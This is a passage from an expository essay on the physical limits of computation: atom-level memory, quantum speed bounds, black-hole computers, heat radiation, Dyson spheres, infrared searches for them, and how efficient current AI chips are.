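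Atoms still set the limit, because 10<sup>43</sup> kilograms contains 5 × 10<sup>68</sup> carbon atoms or 6 × 10<sup>69</sup> hydrogen atoms, however strong the barriers are. But the figure of 10<sup>61</sup> no longer holds. If atoms are already the limit at 3 kelvin, a colder universe would not allow more memory.

The even spacing is unrealistic too. With 10<sup>69</sup> bits spread through the supercluster, each would be about 15 metres from the next, and one atom can't form a barrier that wide. Dense solids solve this problem, because a carbon atom would practically never tunnel through a barrier one bond wide and strong enough for an archive. But the solid must stay in many separate pieces, because a single lump of 10<sup>43</sup> kilograms would collapse into a black hole.

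The assumed mass matters more than either error. Sandberg and colleagues' own inventory of a supercluster lists 4 × 10<sup>42</sup> kilograms of planets and other condensed matter, and 2.7 × 10<sup>45</sup> kilograms of stars. An agent that could take stars apart and use all their atoms would have hundreds of times more memory than one limited to condensed matter.

### How fast matter can compute

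Holding bits ties up matter, and changing them quickly ties up energy as well. For a bit to change, the system storing it must move to a state that a measurement could distinguish from the old one with certainty. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a quantum system with average energy $E$ above its lowest level needs at least the time

$$t = \frac{h}{4E}$$

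where $h$ is Planck's constant, or $2\pi\hbar$. This is the *Margolus-Levitin bound*. It allows at most $4E/h$ distinct states per second, or 6 × 10<sup>33</sup> for each joule.

*Spacetime foam* (2008) gives a short proof. A quantum state is a combination of energy levels $E_n$ with weights $|c_n|^2$ that add up to 1. Over time each level rotates in phase at a rate proportional to its energy. The overlap between the state at the start and at time $t$ is

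$$S(t) = \sum_n |c_n|^2\, e^{-iE_n t/\hbar}$$

and the two states are perfectly distinguishable when $S(t) = 0$. For every $x \ge 0$, it is true that $\cos x \ge 1 - \tfrac{2}{\pi}(x + \sin x)$. Putting $x = E_n t/\hbar$ and averaging over the levels gives

$$\mathrm{Re}\,S \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{4Et}{h} + \frac{2}{\pi}\,\mathrm{Im}\,S$$

When $S = 0$, its real and imaginary parts are both zero, so $4Et/h$ must be at least 1.

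An older bound, $h/4\Delta E$, uses the spread of the energy, $\Delta E$, instead of its average. Margolus and Levitin note that it doesn't limit a system whose average energy is fixed, because the spread can still be arbitrarily large. The two bounds agree when the spread equals the average. Levitin and Toffoli state in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics* (2009) that certain states then reach the limit exactly. One is a quantum bit with equal chances of having energy 0 and energy $2E$.

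Hardware must contain the energy in the Margolus-Levitin bound, but computing does not use it up. A gate containing 2.87 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, the minimum heat for erasing one bit at 300 kelvin, could flip up to 17 trillion times per second and still contain the same energy afterwards. A simulated mind that performs 10<sup>19</sup> bit operations per second needs to contain only 1.7 × 10<sup>−15</sup> joules, about the energy of a single X-ray photon. For goals of this size, the speed bound hardly adds to the matter required.

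Hans-Joachim Bremermann proposed a similar limit in 1962. Dividing a computer's mass-energy by Planck's constant gives $c^2/h$, or 1.36 × 10<sup>50</sup> bits per second per kilogram, a quarter of the Margolus-Levitin rate. But his argument used the energy-time uncertainty principle, and *Quantum speed limits* (2017), a review of the field, reports that its validity is largely disputed. Lloyd says critics accused Bremermann of misinterpreting the principle. Bremermann's limit is therefore best treated as a forerunner of the proven bound.

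Even the proven bound limits distinct states rather than useful operations. In ordinary computers, each operation produces a new state, so a limit on states also limits operations. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes a quantum machine that passes through only about three fully distinguishable states, however many gates it performs. Its step counter is in a superposition of many steps at once, like a wave stretched along the program. The wave moves forward so smoothly that it always overlaps heavily with where it was a few gates earlier. The program has steps that do nothing at either end, so the wave starts before the first gate and almost always ends after the last. In Jordan's example, the final measurement finds a finished computation at least 88% of the time.

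With this design, the number of gates per second for each joule grows in proportion to the length of the program, without limit. (Jordan prints the Margolus-Levitin bound as $h/2E$, twice the correct minimum, but the argument does not depend on the factor.) The hardware grows too, because the counter has one quantum bit per step. The example has five steps for each useful gate, so a program of 10<sup>24</sup> gates needs a counter of 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> bits, or 100 grams at one bit per carbon atom. A counter that stored its position in binary would need far fewer bits, but each interaction would involve many bits instead of at most four.

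Jordan concludes that energy alone cannot limit the speed of computation, and that a limit also requires assumptions about how densely information can be packed and how fast signals can travel. Meeting the energy bound also doesn't guarantee a working computer. *Quantum Frequential Computing* (2024) points out that a useful computer needs much more structure than a system that only passes through distinct states.

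### One kilogram at the limit

Lloyd applied the Margolus-Levitin bound to a one-kilogram, one-litre computer. If all its mass-energy, 9 × 10<sup>16</sup> joules, took part in the computation, the computer could perform 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations per second.

He calculated its memory from the largest entropy that this much energy can have in a litre, because entropy counts the available states. To reach the maximum, the matter must turn into radiation, and at 590 million kelvin a litre of light has an energy of one kilogram times $c^2$. Its entropy is

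$$S = \frac{4E}{3T} = 2.04 \times 10^8 \text{ joules per kelvin}$$

and dividing by $k \ln 2$ gives 2.1 × 10<sup>31</sup> bits. Other kinds of particle would add a little, but even ten thousand times as many kinds would only increase the memory tenfold. Each bit could flip about 10<sup>19</sup> times per second.

Lloyd compares the state of this memory to a thermonuclear explosion, and nobody knows how to contain or program it. He also describes real events at similar extremes, such as the collision of two heavy nuclei in the accelerator at Brookhaven, which lasts long enough for about 10,000 operations on some 10,000 bits. Physicists can program the collision in the sense that they can choose the speeds of the nuclei, but they can use it to compute only how nuclei collide.

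Errors would also overwhelm the machine. If it radiated erroneous bits from its surface at its own temperature, it could remove about 4 × 10<sup>41</sup> per second, so at full speed it could tolerate less than one error per billion operations. The radiation would carry away 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, slightly more than the Sun's output, and the computer would lose its entire mass-energy in a quarter of a nanosecond unless something replaced it. Lloyd takes this as a clear reason to run well below the maximum speed. (He gives the surface area as 0.01 square metres, which would reduce both the removal rate and the power to a sixth, but a litre cube has 0.06, which fits his figure for the power.)

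His estimate for ordinary matter is more useful. A kilogram contains about 10<sup>25</sup> nuclei, each of which might hold a bit. The electrical forces between nuclei and electrons allow about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per bit per second, so the total is about 10<sup>40</sup> operations per second. By the Margolus-Levitin bound, this takes at least 1.7 million joules, or about one electronvolt per atom, which is typical of chemistry. The rest of the mass-energy isn't used for computing, but it keeps the machine solid.

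For some goals, memory limits the hardware long before speed does. If each simulated mind needs 10<sup>19</sup> bit operations per second and the 10,000 terabytes of memory that Izhikevich wanted for his brain simulation, a kilogram of ordinary matter is fast enough to run 10<sup>21</sup> minds but can store only about 125 million. A kilogram of carbon storing one bit per atom can hold 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> digits of pi.

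### Signals across a large machine

The Margolus-Levitin bound does not depend on how a machine divides its energy. As Lloyd explains, a joule in one gate allows 6 × 10<sup>33</sup> operations per second, and a joule shared equally among a million gates allows each a millionth of that rate. The division affects only how many operations can happen one after another.

A signal needs at least the time $2R/c$ to cross a machine of radius $R$. If each step depends on results from the far side of the machine, this delay limits the number of steps:

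| Width of the machine | Minimum crossing time | Dependent steps per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 centimetre | 33 picoseconds | 9.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> |
| 10 centimetres | 0.33 nanoseconds | 9.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> |
| The Earth | 43 milliseconds | 740 million |
| The Earth's orbit | 17 minutes | 32,000 |
| A supercluster | 326 million years | one every 326 million years |

Lloyd measures how parallel a computer is by dividing the time light takes to cross it by the time a bit takes to flip. For his one-litre computer the ratio is about 10<sup>10</sup>. A machine 10 centimetres wide, made of ordinary matter and running at 10<sup>15</sup> operations per bit per second, has a ratio of about 330,000. At these speeds, even a small computer consists of many regions that must work mostly independently.

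A long chain of dependent steps therefore runs best on a compact machine with its energy concentrated in a few fast gates. The distance between parts of the hardware hardly matters for a proof search or for a large population of minds with little contact. But a single mind whose parts must exchange information every 10 milliseconds can't be more than 3,000 kilometres across.

An agent that doesn't care about speed can avoid this restriction. Sandberg and colleagues note that a civilisation whose experience of time depends on its rate of computation would not notice the delays. Signals could still cross a supercluster-sized machine about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> times if it ran until protons decay in 10<sup>34</sup> years. But they could cross a machine 10 centimetres wide as many times in about 325 million years, which is roughly how long a signal takes to cross the supercluster once.

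Over much longer distances, the delay becomes infinite, because the accelerating expansion of the universe will eventually cut off contact between groups of galaxies that gravity does not bind together. Sandberg and colleagues point out that expanding far beyond a supercluster is then much less valuable to a civilisation that wants all its parts to share what they know. This limits how much matter an agent can use for one connected archive, but an agent that cares only about the number of minds can also use matter in regions that can never communicate again.

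### Black holes and the Bekenstein bound

Making a machine smaller reduces delays, but it also reduces the memory. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived a limit on the entropy of anything with energy $E$ that fits inside a sphere of radius $R$. In bits, the *Bekenstein bound* is

$$I \le \frac{2\pi R E}{\hbar c \ln 2}$$

For a kilogram in a one-litre sphere, Bekenstein's bound is 1.6 × 10<sup>42</sup> bits, nearly a hundred billion times the memory that Lloyd calculated for a litre of radiation. This is far too high to constrain ordinary machines. The bound is also less secure than the Margolus-Levitin bound, because Bekenstein's argument relied on the thermodynamics of black holes, which nobody has tested directly.

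Black holes reach the bound exactly. A kilogram of matter would become one if compressed to a radius of 1.5 × 10<sup>−27</sup> metres, far smaller than a proton. Lloyd calculates that it would hold only 3.8 × 10<sup>16</sup> bits, about twice the capacity of the pi server's drives. Its maximum speed would still be 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations per second. A signal could travel around it in about the time a bit takes to flip, so it could perform an entirely serial computation without waiting for signals.

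The memory of a black hole is proportional to the square of its mass, so large ones store far more per kilogram. Above about 1.3 billion kilograms, a black hole would hold more bits than the same mass of carbon at one bit per atom, but those bits may not be retrievable. Lloyd imagines encoding a program in the matter that forms the black hole and reading the answer from the faint radiation it gives off as it evaporates. This works only if the radiation preserves the information, and checking that would require a theory of quantum gravity, which physicists don't yet have.

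A one-kilogram black hole would also evaporate after about 10<sup>−19</sup> seconds, performing at most about 10<sup>32</sup> operations in that time. A kilogram of ordinary matter running at 10<sup>40</sup> operations per second would do as many in ten nanoseconds without being used up.

| One kilogram of hardware | Bits | Operations per second | Could anyone build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid-state drives | 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> | – | Yes |
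| Ordinary matter, one bit per atom | 10<sup>25</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>40</sup> | Only for small numbers of atoms |
| Radiation in one litre | 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>50</sup> | No known way to contain or control it |
| Black hole | 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 5 × 10<sup>50</sup>, for 10<sup>−19</sup> seconds | No known way to make, program or read it |

One bit per atom is the most sensible figure for estimating the least matter a goal requires, because it relies on physics that experimenters already use. The corresponding speed of 10<sup>40</sup> operations per second is much less realistic. Even if only one operation in 10<sup>15</sup> went wrong, and correcting each error meant erasing 50 bits, a kilogram of such hardware at room temperature would release at least 1.4 megawatts of heat.

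## Removing the heat

Suppose the kilogram of computing matter that releases 1.4 megawatts of heat is a cube of diamond, 6.6 centimetres across, floating in space with all the electricity it can use. To radiate 1.4 megawatts from its own surface, the cube would have to be at about 5,500 kelvin, nearly as hot as the surface of the Sun. It would get even hotter than that, because erasing a bit releases more heat at a higher temperature. To stay at 300 kelvin, the cube needs a radiator, such as a flat panel of about 1,500 square metres that radiates from both sides. Even if the panel were as light as a solar sail, at 5 grams per square metre, it would have over seven times the computer's mass. A bigger power supply wouldn't help, because the extra energy would also end up as heat.

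On Earth, air and water carry heat away from a computer. But the planet can lose heat only by radiating it into space, so the same limit applies in the end.

### How much heat a surface can radiate

A perfectly black surface of area $A$ at absolute temperature $T$ radiates a power of

$$P = \sigma A T^4$$

where $\sigma$ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10<sup>−8</sup> watts per square metre per kelvin<sup>4</sup>. Real surfaces radiate somewhat less. Because of the fourth power, a surface at half the temperature radiates only a sixteenth as much. In space, a two-sided panel of 1.7 square metres could radiate the pi server's 1,600 watts at 300 kelvin, but at 30 kelvin the panel would have to cover 17,000 square metres, and at 12 kelvin 68 hectares.

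Erasing $N$ random bits per second releases at least $NkT \ln 2$ of heat, which requires a radiating area of

$$A = \frac{N k \ln 2}{\sigma T^3}$$

An agent can therefore halve the energy it uses for these erasures by halving the temperature, but it then needs eight times the area. For modest goals the area is tiny. At 300 kelvin, a panel smaller than a fingernail could radiate the 29 milliwatts from a simulated mind that erases one random bit in every operation.

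A radiator also has a lowest useful temperature. In deep space it absorbs the cosmic background radiation, which is at 2.7 kelvin, so at 3 kelvin its net heat loss is only about a third of what it emits, and at 2.7 kelvin it loses no net heat. *Slysh haloes* (Garrett, 2026) puts the practical minimum within our galaxy at 3.5 to 4 kelvin, because starlight warms the radiator slightly.

### A shell around the Sun

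In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with structures that capture most of its light. Such a *Dyson sphere* would have to be a swarm of separate satellites, since a solid shell would not be stable, but a shell is easier to calculate. At a radius $R$ around a star of luminosity $L$, it settles at the temperature at which it radiates as much as it absorbs:

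$$T = \left(\frac{L}{4\pi R^2 \sigma}\right)^{1/4}$$

The Sun's output is 3.83 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts. A shell around it at Earth's distance (one astronomical unit, or au), radiating outward, would be at 394 kelvin, or 121 °C. The 278 kelvin that astronomers often give for this distance applies to a small ball, which radiates from its whole surface while absorbing sunlight over only a quarter of that area. A shell's inner face can't lose heat this way because its radiation lands on the opposite side of the shell.

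At 394 kelvin, erasing a random bit takes at least 3.8 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules, so the Sun's whole output could power at most about 10<sup>47</sup> erasures per second. A shell with four times the radius would be at half the temperature and could erase twice as many bits per second, but it would have sixteen times the area.

Turning sunlight into work reduces these numbers. An engine can convert at most a fraction $1 - T/T_*$ of the light, where $T_*$ is the temperature of the Sun's surface, about 5,770 kelvin. At 394 kelvin, this limit is 93%. A more realistic formula for heat engines running at full power, $1 - \sqrt{T/T_*}$, gives 74%. Solar panels with an efficiency of 20% would power about 2 × 10<sup>46</sup> erasures per second. The shell would be no cooler, because it must also radiate the wasted sunlight as heat.

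The table assumes the best possible conversion of sunlight. The masses are for film at 5 grams per square metre and exclude the computers.

| Radius of shell | Temperature | Erasures per second | Mass of film |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 au | 787 K | 4.4 × 10<sup>46</sup> | 9 × 10<sup>19</sup> kg |
| 1 au | 394 K | 9.5 × 10<sup>46</sup> | 1.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> kg |
| 4 au | 197 K | 2.0 × 10<sup>47</sup> | 2.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> kg |
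| 16 au | 98 K | 4.0 × 10<sup>47</sup> | 3.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> kg |
| 1,080 au | 12 K | 3.3 × 10<sup>48</sup> | 1.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> kg |

The film at Earth's distance has about one and a half times the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres, and that in the last row has most of the mass of Jupiter. Thinner film would save matter, but sunlight pushes film outward, which limits how thin it can be. Garrett calculates that film lighter than about 0.8 grams per square metre cannot orbit the Sun at any distance. A sheet lighter than about 1.5 grams per square metre would escape if it were unfurled from a body in a circular orbit.

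### The best use of a limited amount of matter

Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, asks how a civilisation should arrange matter around a star if it wants to compute. He treats the Dyson sphere as a machine that must release energy as fast as it collects it. Sunlight carries little entropy for its energy because the Sun is hot. The same energy leaves the cooler sphere with more entropy, and at best all the added entropy comes from erased bits. This gives a maximum rate of

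$$r = \frac{4}{3}\,\frac{L}{kT\ln 2}\left(1 - \frac{T}{T_*}\right)$$

which for a shell at Earth's distance is 1.3 × 10<sup>47</sup> erasures per second. To reach this efficiency, Wright assumes that the sphere can use optical circulators. These devices send incoming and outgoing light along different paths, so that the sphere does not radiate back towards the star. (Three of his printed efficiency formulas have their ratios upside down, but his results use the correct form.)

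The factor of 4/3, which seems to break the Landauer bound, arises because radiation from a black surface carries a third more entropy than the surface loses by emitting it. An ideal machine could use this extra capacity to erase more bits. An ordinary radiator shining into empty space would waste the capacity by creating the extra entropy itself, and a computer passing its heat to such a radiator would still release $kT \ln 2$ per bit. The lower figures in the table are therefore safer.

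For a complete sphere, the rate of computation is roughly proportional to the square root of the radius, and so to the fourth root of the mass. Doubling the rate therefore takes about sixteen times the mass. Wright concludes that even a civilisation with a great deal of matter would probably build fairly small, warm spheres.

A civilisation with only enough matter for a few satellites should put them close to its star. One square metre of panel at Earth's distance from the Sun, radiating from one side, could power 3.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> erasures per second. At 0.155 au, well inside Mercury's orbit, the panel would be at 1,000 kelvin and could power 4.9 × 10<sup>24</sup>, nearly fifteen times as many, because it would receive 42 times as much sunlight, though it would erase fewer bits per joule. The best distance for computing, by Wright's formula, is 1.8 times the Sun's radius. A panel there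 would be at about 4,300 kelvin, hot enough to melt tungsten, so in practice the satellites should be as close as their components can tolerate.

As more satellites join the swarm, they begin to shade one another. If the satellites are in random orbits and their total area is $\tau$ times that of a sphere at their distance, they catch a fraction $1 - e^{-\tau}$ of the light. Wright finds that the best distance for computing is typically about 70% of the radius of a complete shell with the same area. At that distance, $\tau$ is about 2 and the swarm catches about 87% of the light.

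Garrett accepts these relationships but argues for building in the cold. At 12 kelvin, a joule can erase 33 times as many bits as at 394 kelvin. He imagines a "Slysh halo", a sparse swarm at 5 to 28 kelvin, which around the Sun would lie between about 100 and 3,000 au. The swarm would need no extra collectors in the weak sunlight there, because a thin sheet that absorbs sunlight on one face and radiates from both is in balance at the local temperature. The radiator can therefore serve as its own collector at any distance. Superconducting inductors like DeBenedictis's would also need no refrigerator if they were far enough from the Sun. Garrett puts that distance at about 9 au for materials that superconduct below 93 kelvin, and about 900 au for niobium, which has to be below 9.3 kelvin.

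A halo at 12 kelvin that used as much power as humanity does today, 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> watts, would need 4 × 10<sup>13</sup> kilograms of film, about a fifth of the mass of Halley's comet. Using the Sun's entire output at that temperature would take 0.4 times the mass of Jupiter in film (half the figure in the table, because free-flying panels radiate from both sides). Around a red dwarf with 0.15% of the Sun's luminosity, capturing all the star's output would take a fifth of the Earth's mass. The 12-kelvin zone would be 21 au from the star instead of about 540, so a signal from the star would reach it in three hours rather than three days.

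Garrett's case is convincing for a civilisation that already captures nearly all of its star's light, because it can compute more only by using each joule more efficiently. His case is weaker for the sparse halo he proposes, which lets almost all the starlight escape and so is not limited by energy. A panel at 394 kelvin can power about 35,000 times as many erasures per second as one at 12 kelvin, so the civilisation would get more computation from the same film by moving it inward. Garrett says nobody can know in advance whether matter or energy would be the tighter limit.

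### Nested shells

In the 1990s Robert Bradbury proposed the *Matrioshka brain*, a set of computing Dyson spheres nested like Russian dolls. The innermost sphere runs on starlight, the next on the waste heat of the first, and so on outward. *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (2016) suggests the same arrangement for swarms, with the cosmic background as the lowest possible temperature.

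Wright shows that nesting gains nothing for a computer at the Landauer bound. Suppose that an inner shell is at temperature $T_1$ and an outer one at $T_2$. Their combined rate is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{T_1}\left(1 - \frac{T_1}{T_*}\right) + \frac{1}{T_2}\left(1 - \frac{T_2}{T_1}\right) = \frac{1}{T_2} - \frac{1}{T_*}$$

The inner shell's temperature cancels out, so the outer shell could do just as much computing alone. With less efficient engines, the inner shell reduces the total amount of computing. Each extra shell also takes matter and maintenance, so a single shell is best.

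The result changes for computers far above the Landauer bound, if the energy they use per operation does not depend on temperature. Each shell can then turn most of the incoming heat back into work, compute with it, and pass the resulting heat to the next shell. In Wright's example, five shells at 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 kelvin perform work at 3.56 times the star's luminosity. The total exceeds the star's output because the shells use the same energy several times, at successively lower temperatures. The coldest shell is the least worthwhile, because the other four do about four-fifths of the work with roughly an eightieth of the total area.

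A Matrioshka brain is therefore a good design for inefficient computers. A civilisation able to build one might have more efficient computers, and so less reason to nest them.

### Computing with dust from old stars

A forecast about Earth led Greg Laughlin, Fred Adams and colleagues to consider star-sized computers. In a working paper summarised in Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021), they project that if computing keeps growing, it will need as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun in about a century. The planet intercepts about 1.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts of sunlight, enough for 6 × 10<sup>37</sup> bit erasures per second at 300 kelvin.

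Plentiful fusion power would not remove this limit. If fusion-powered computers released as much heat as the Earth now absorbs from the Sun, the planet would have to radiate twice as much heat as it does today. Its absolute temperature would rise by about 19%. If the atmosphere trapped heat in the same proportion as it does now, the average surface temperature would rise from 15 °C to nearly 70 °C.

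The forecast's weakest point is its assumption that exponential growth continues for a century. Errors in today's figures matter much less. If demand doubled every two years, overestimating today's demand a thousandfold would make the predicted date only about twenty years too early. Laughlin, Adams and colleagues think that practical reversible computing could prevent the crisis. Otherwise, they say, the economy must stop growing exponentially or grow without using ever more computation.

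Their astronomical proposal uses *asymptotic giant branch stars*, swollen stars near the end of their lives that shed large amounts of carbon-rich and silicate dust. The dust would assemble into tiny devices that communicate by radio as they drift outward, so the star would supply both the energy and the raw material. The resulting cloud would have these properties:

- a size of about 220 au
- a temperature of 150 to 200 kelvin
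- about the mass of the Earth
- a maximum rate of 3 × 10<sup>50</sup> bits per second

These figures are reasonably consistent. At 156 kelvin, 3 × 10<sup>50</sup> erasures per second need at least 4.5 × 10<sup>29</sup> watts, about 1,200 times the Sun's output. A shell with a radius of 220 au around a star of that luminosity would be at 156 kelvin.

Dust is also a good radiator because small grains have a large surface area for their mass. The Earth's mass spread evenly over a sphere of that size would be under half a gram per square metre, a tenth of the figure for Garrett's film. *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* notes that interstellar dust captures starlight well and is typically at only 20 kelvin, and suggests that a society trying to maximise computation would probably use something like it.

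However, the outflow would carry the computer away, so the civilisation would have to rebuild it about every 300 years. The phase in which a star produces so much dust lasts only about 10,000 years. Light would take some 30 hours to travel 220 au, so the cloud would be slow at long computations in which each step depends on the one before. In some places, nature already supplies the necessary matter and cooling surface, but nobody has shown how to make drifting grains assemble into working computers.

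### Why refrigeration does not avoid the cost

Refrigeration brought the superconducting memory bit no closer to the Landauer bound, and the same is true at any temperature. Moving heat $Q$ from a temperature $T$ to surroundings at $T_{\text{amb}}$ takes at least

$$W = Q\,\frac{T_{\text{amb}} - T}{T}$$

so the surroundings receive $Q + W = Q\,T_{\text{amb}}/T$. For one erased bit, $Q$ is $kT \ln 2$ and the total is $kT_{\text{amb}} \ln 2$, just as if the computer had been at the temperature of the surroundings all along. The temperature of the radiator sets the minimum, however cold the computer is.

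A heat pump that raises the radiator's temperature from 300 to 600 kelvin doubles the heat the radiator must get rid of, but each square metre then radiates sixteen times as much. The radiator can therefore be an eighth of the area, which might suit an agent with plenty of energy and little matter.

Sandberg and colleagues call cooling the hardware in the first place "itself dissipative", because moving heat into a hotter environment takes work. Bennett and colleagues reply that cooling requires negentropy but does not necessarily destroy it, since an ideal heat pump can run backwards. Such a pump would need about 3 kilojoules of work to cool a litre of water from 20 °C to just above freezing, and could recover that work as the water warmed up again.

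By this reasoning, the agent can in principle cool its computer to reduce errors and later recover the work used to cool it. Real refrigerators and engines would lose some of that work, and heat leaking through the insulation would have to be pumped out continually. Even in principle, the agent cannot recover the work needed to remove the heat produced by erasing information.

Bennett and colleagues also argue that connecting a computer to the coldest bath available is not the most efficient way to cool it. Letting heat flow freely from a warm computer to a cold bath wastes negentropy, because a heat engine between them could have used the temperature difference.

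The entropy also doesn't have to go into space immediately. Objects that are not yet in equilibrium with one another can absorb some of it. A litre of water at 100 °C and another at 20 °C have about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> bits of negentropy between them, so an ideal machine could use them to erase that many bits without a radiator. Afterwards both litres would be at the same temperature and could absorb no more.

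A computer running on starlight soon exhausts such reserves because energy keeps arriving. Garrett notes that chemical storage holds at most about one electronvolt per atom. At that density, an Earth's mass of material could store only about 16 hours of the Sun's output. Sending the energy away as a laser beam would not remove the entropy, because a narrow beam of nearly a single wavelength carries almost none. A long-lived star-powered computer therefore has to radiate heat, which astronomers can look for.

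### Looking for waste heat

A sphere that absorbs starlight and re-radiates it at a few hundred kelvin makes a star unusually bright in the mid-infrared. Only three space telescopes, IRAS, AKARI and WISE, have surveyed the whole sky at these wavelengths. According to Wright, the first thorough search for such spheres used IRAS data and was published in 2009. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2015), known as G-HAT, examined the reddest extended sources in the WISE data, and Wright credits the project with the first WISE limits on sources outside our galaxy.

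Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University, searches for partial Dyson spheres around individual stars. Its first paper, in 2022, set upper limits on how common these spheres are out to about 16,000 light years. The limits were fairly weak except for spheres that block most of their star's light, because young stars surrounded by dust look much like stars with partial spheres.

For the second *Project Hephaistos* paper, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) searched about five million stars within 980 light years and found seven with an unexplained infrared excess, all of them small red dwarfs. In a later *Project Hephaistos* paper, Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) added three more (H, I and J) whose infrared signals had been too weak for the original selection. They found that all ten looked like ordinary red dwarfs apart from the excess, and that those with spectra showed no signs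 of being young, which would have explained so much dust.

Background galaxies seem to explain many of them. WISE blurred together objects within 6 to 12 arcseconds of each other, so it could not separate a nearby star from a dusty galaxy far behind it. *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) reported radio sources near A, B and G. Sharper radio images then showed that the source near G is a distant galaxy with an active black hole at its centre.

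In *Project Hephaistos*, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) observed D and E with the James Webb Space Telescope. They found a galaxy about one arcsecond from each star. A Dyson sphere of the proposed temperature would appear less than a hundredth of an arcsecond wide, so neither galaxy's light can come from a structure around the star. At a wavelength of 15 micrometres, the star supplies only about 2% of the light in D and 10% in E.

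*Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (Ren, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) compares the positions of the stars with the centres of the infrared emission and checks deeper images for faint neighbours. The table combines these results with those from the telescopes. It also lists the temperature and share of starlight that a Dyson sphere would need to explain the WISE data.

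| Candidate | Temperature | Share of starlight | Evidence by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 138 K | 8% | Radio source suggests a background galaxy |
| B | 275 K | 7% | Significant background contamination |
| C | 187 K | 14% | Significant background contamination |
| D | 178 K | 16% | Background galaxy, seen with Webb |
| E | 180 K | 8% | Background galaxy, seen with Webb |
| F | 176 K | 17% | Marginal signs of contamination |
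| G | 100 K | 13% | Background galaxy, seen in radio images |
| H | 130 K | 10% | Marginal signs of contamination |
| I | 99 K | 15% | No obvious contamination found |
| J | 114 K | 6% | Marginal signs of contamination |

Candidate I remains unexplained, but that is weak evidence for a Dyson sphere. Ren and colleagues found no obvious contamination around candidate D either, and Webb later showed a galaxy there. By one estimate, dusty galaxies of this type are common enough that chance alignments among five million stars could account for all seven original candidates. There is even less support for the dust computers. Laughlin, Adams and colleagues counted about 200 WISE objects with the right temperature and brightness, but selected them only by those basic characteristics.

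Even if every candidate turns out to be a galaxy, the searches could have missed colder technology. Garrett points out that they can detect technology only at roughly 100 to 600 kelvin, and a halo at 12 kelvin would radiate mainly at longer wavelengths. It would give off the same total power as a warmer halo, but would have to be larger to do so. He argues that existing surveys of nearby stars at these longer wavelengths could reveal a source of about 7 × 10<sup>19</sup> watts at a distance of 33 light years. That would be a great improvement, but it is still 3.5 million times the power that humanity uses.

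Searches for waste heat do not test the necessity claim. Only a computation that runs without hardware or free energy would refute it, and an infrared survey cannot look for that. Finding no waste heat could mean that there are no other civilisations, or that they have satiable goals, use efficient computers or are waiting for a colder universe. Finding a Dyson sphere would show how much energy one civilisation uses, not the minimum it needs. The searches are more relevant to the acquisition claim, because a lasting absence of waste heat would be mild evidence against the idea that civilisations are common and usually take over whole stars.

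## How far existing computers and brains are from the limits

We can estimate the resources a computation would need on real hardware by multiplying its theoretical physical minimum by the inefficiency of an existing machine. We calculate that inefficiency from data about the machine, and the result depends heavily on what we count as one operation.

### From watts to bit operations

Vera Rubin is a system that the chip company NVIDIA currently sells for AI data centres. According to NVIDIA, a 100-megawatt site can run 40,000 Rubin processors, which together perform up to 1.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Four steps turn this into energy per bit operation:

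1. Dividing the power by the rate gives 6.25 × 10<sup>−13</sup> joules, or 625 femtojoules, per FLOP.
2. Chip makers usually count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, so the pair takes 1,250 femtojoules.
3. A 16-bit floating-point number has 11 significant binary digits. Long multiplication of two such numbers takes about 670 bit operations, and we can assume that adding the product to a 32-bit running total brings the pair to about 1,000.
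4. Each bit operation therefore uses about 1.25 × 10<sup>−15</sup> joules, which is 440,000 times the Landauer bound at 300 kelvin.

The third step is the least certain. *Bridging the Band Gap* (Tye, Hofmann and Stanley-Marbell, 2021) gives a round figure of a thousand gates for multiplying and adding 32-bit numbers, but the same method of counting gives more than three times as many.

The power figures are more consistent. The same site can perform 1.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second on 4-bit numbers, at 71 femtojoules each. NVIDIA's *DGX Rubin NVL8* lists 2.8 × 10<sup>17</sup> such operations per second for a server with eight Rubin processors, and PNY's *NVIDIA DGX Rubin NVL8* gives its power as about 24 kilowatts, which makes 86 femtojoules per operation. The site's figure is oddly lower than the server's, even though it includes networks and cooling. The site's power comes to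 2,500 watts per processor and the server's to 3,000, so NVIDIA presumably expects processors on a large site to draw less than their maximum. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* gives 1,400 watts and 1.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations per second for the previous generation's B300 chip alone, or 93 femtojoules per operation.

All these rates are peak rates. *Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an NVIDIA B200 processor ran 13% to 21% faster in its first few hundred milliseconds of heavy work than after its power limit took effect.

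A simulated mind running at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOPs per second performs about 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> bit operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If each operation erased one random bit, the minimum power would be 1.4 milliwatts. At 440,000 times that minimum, the mind would use about 630 watts. But if it also needed Izhikevich's 10,000 terabytes, all in the processors' own fast memory, it would need about 35,000 Rubin processors, or most of the 100-megawatt site.

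### Where the energy goes

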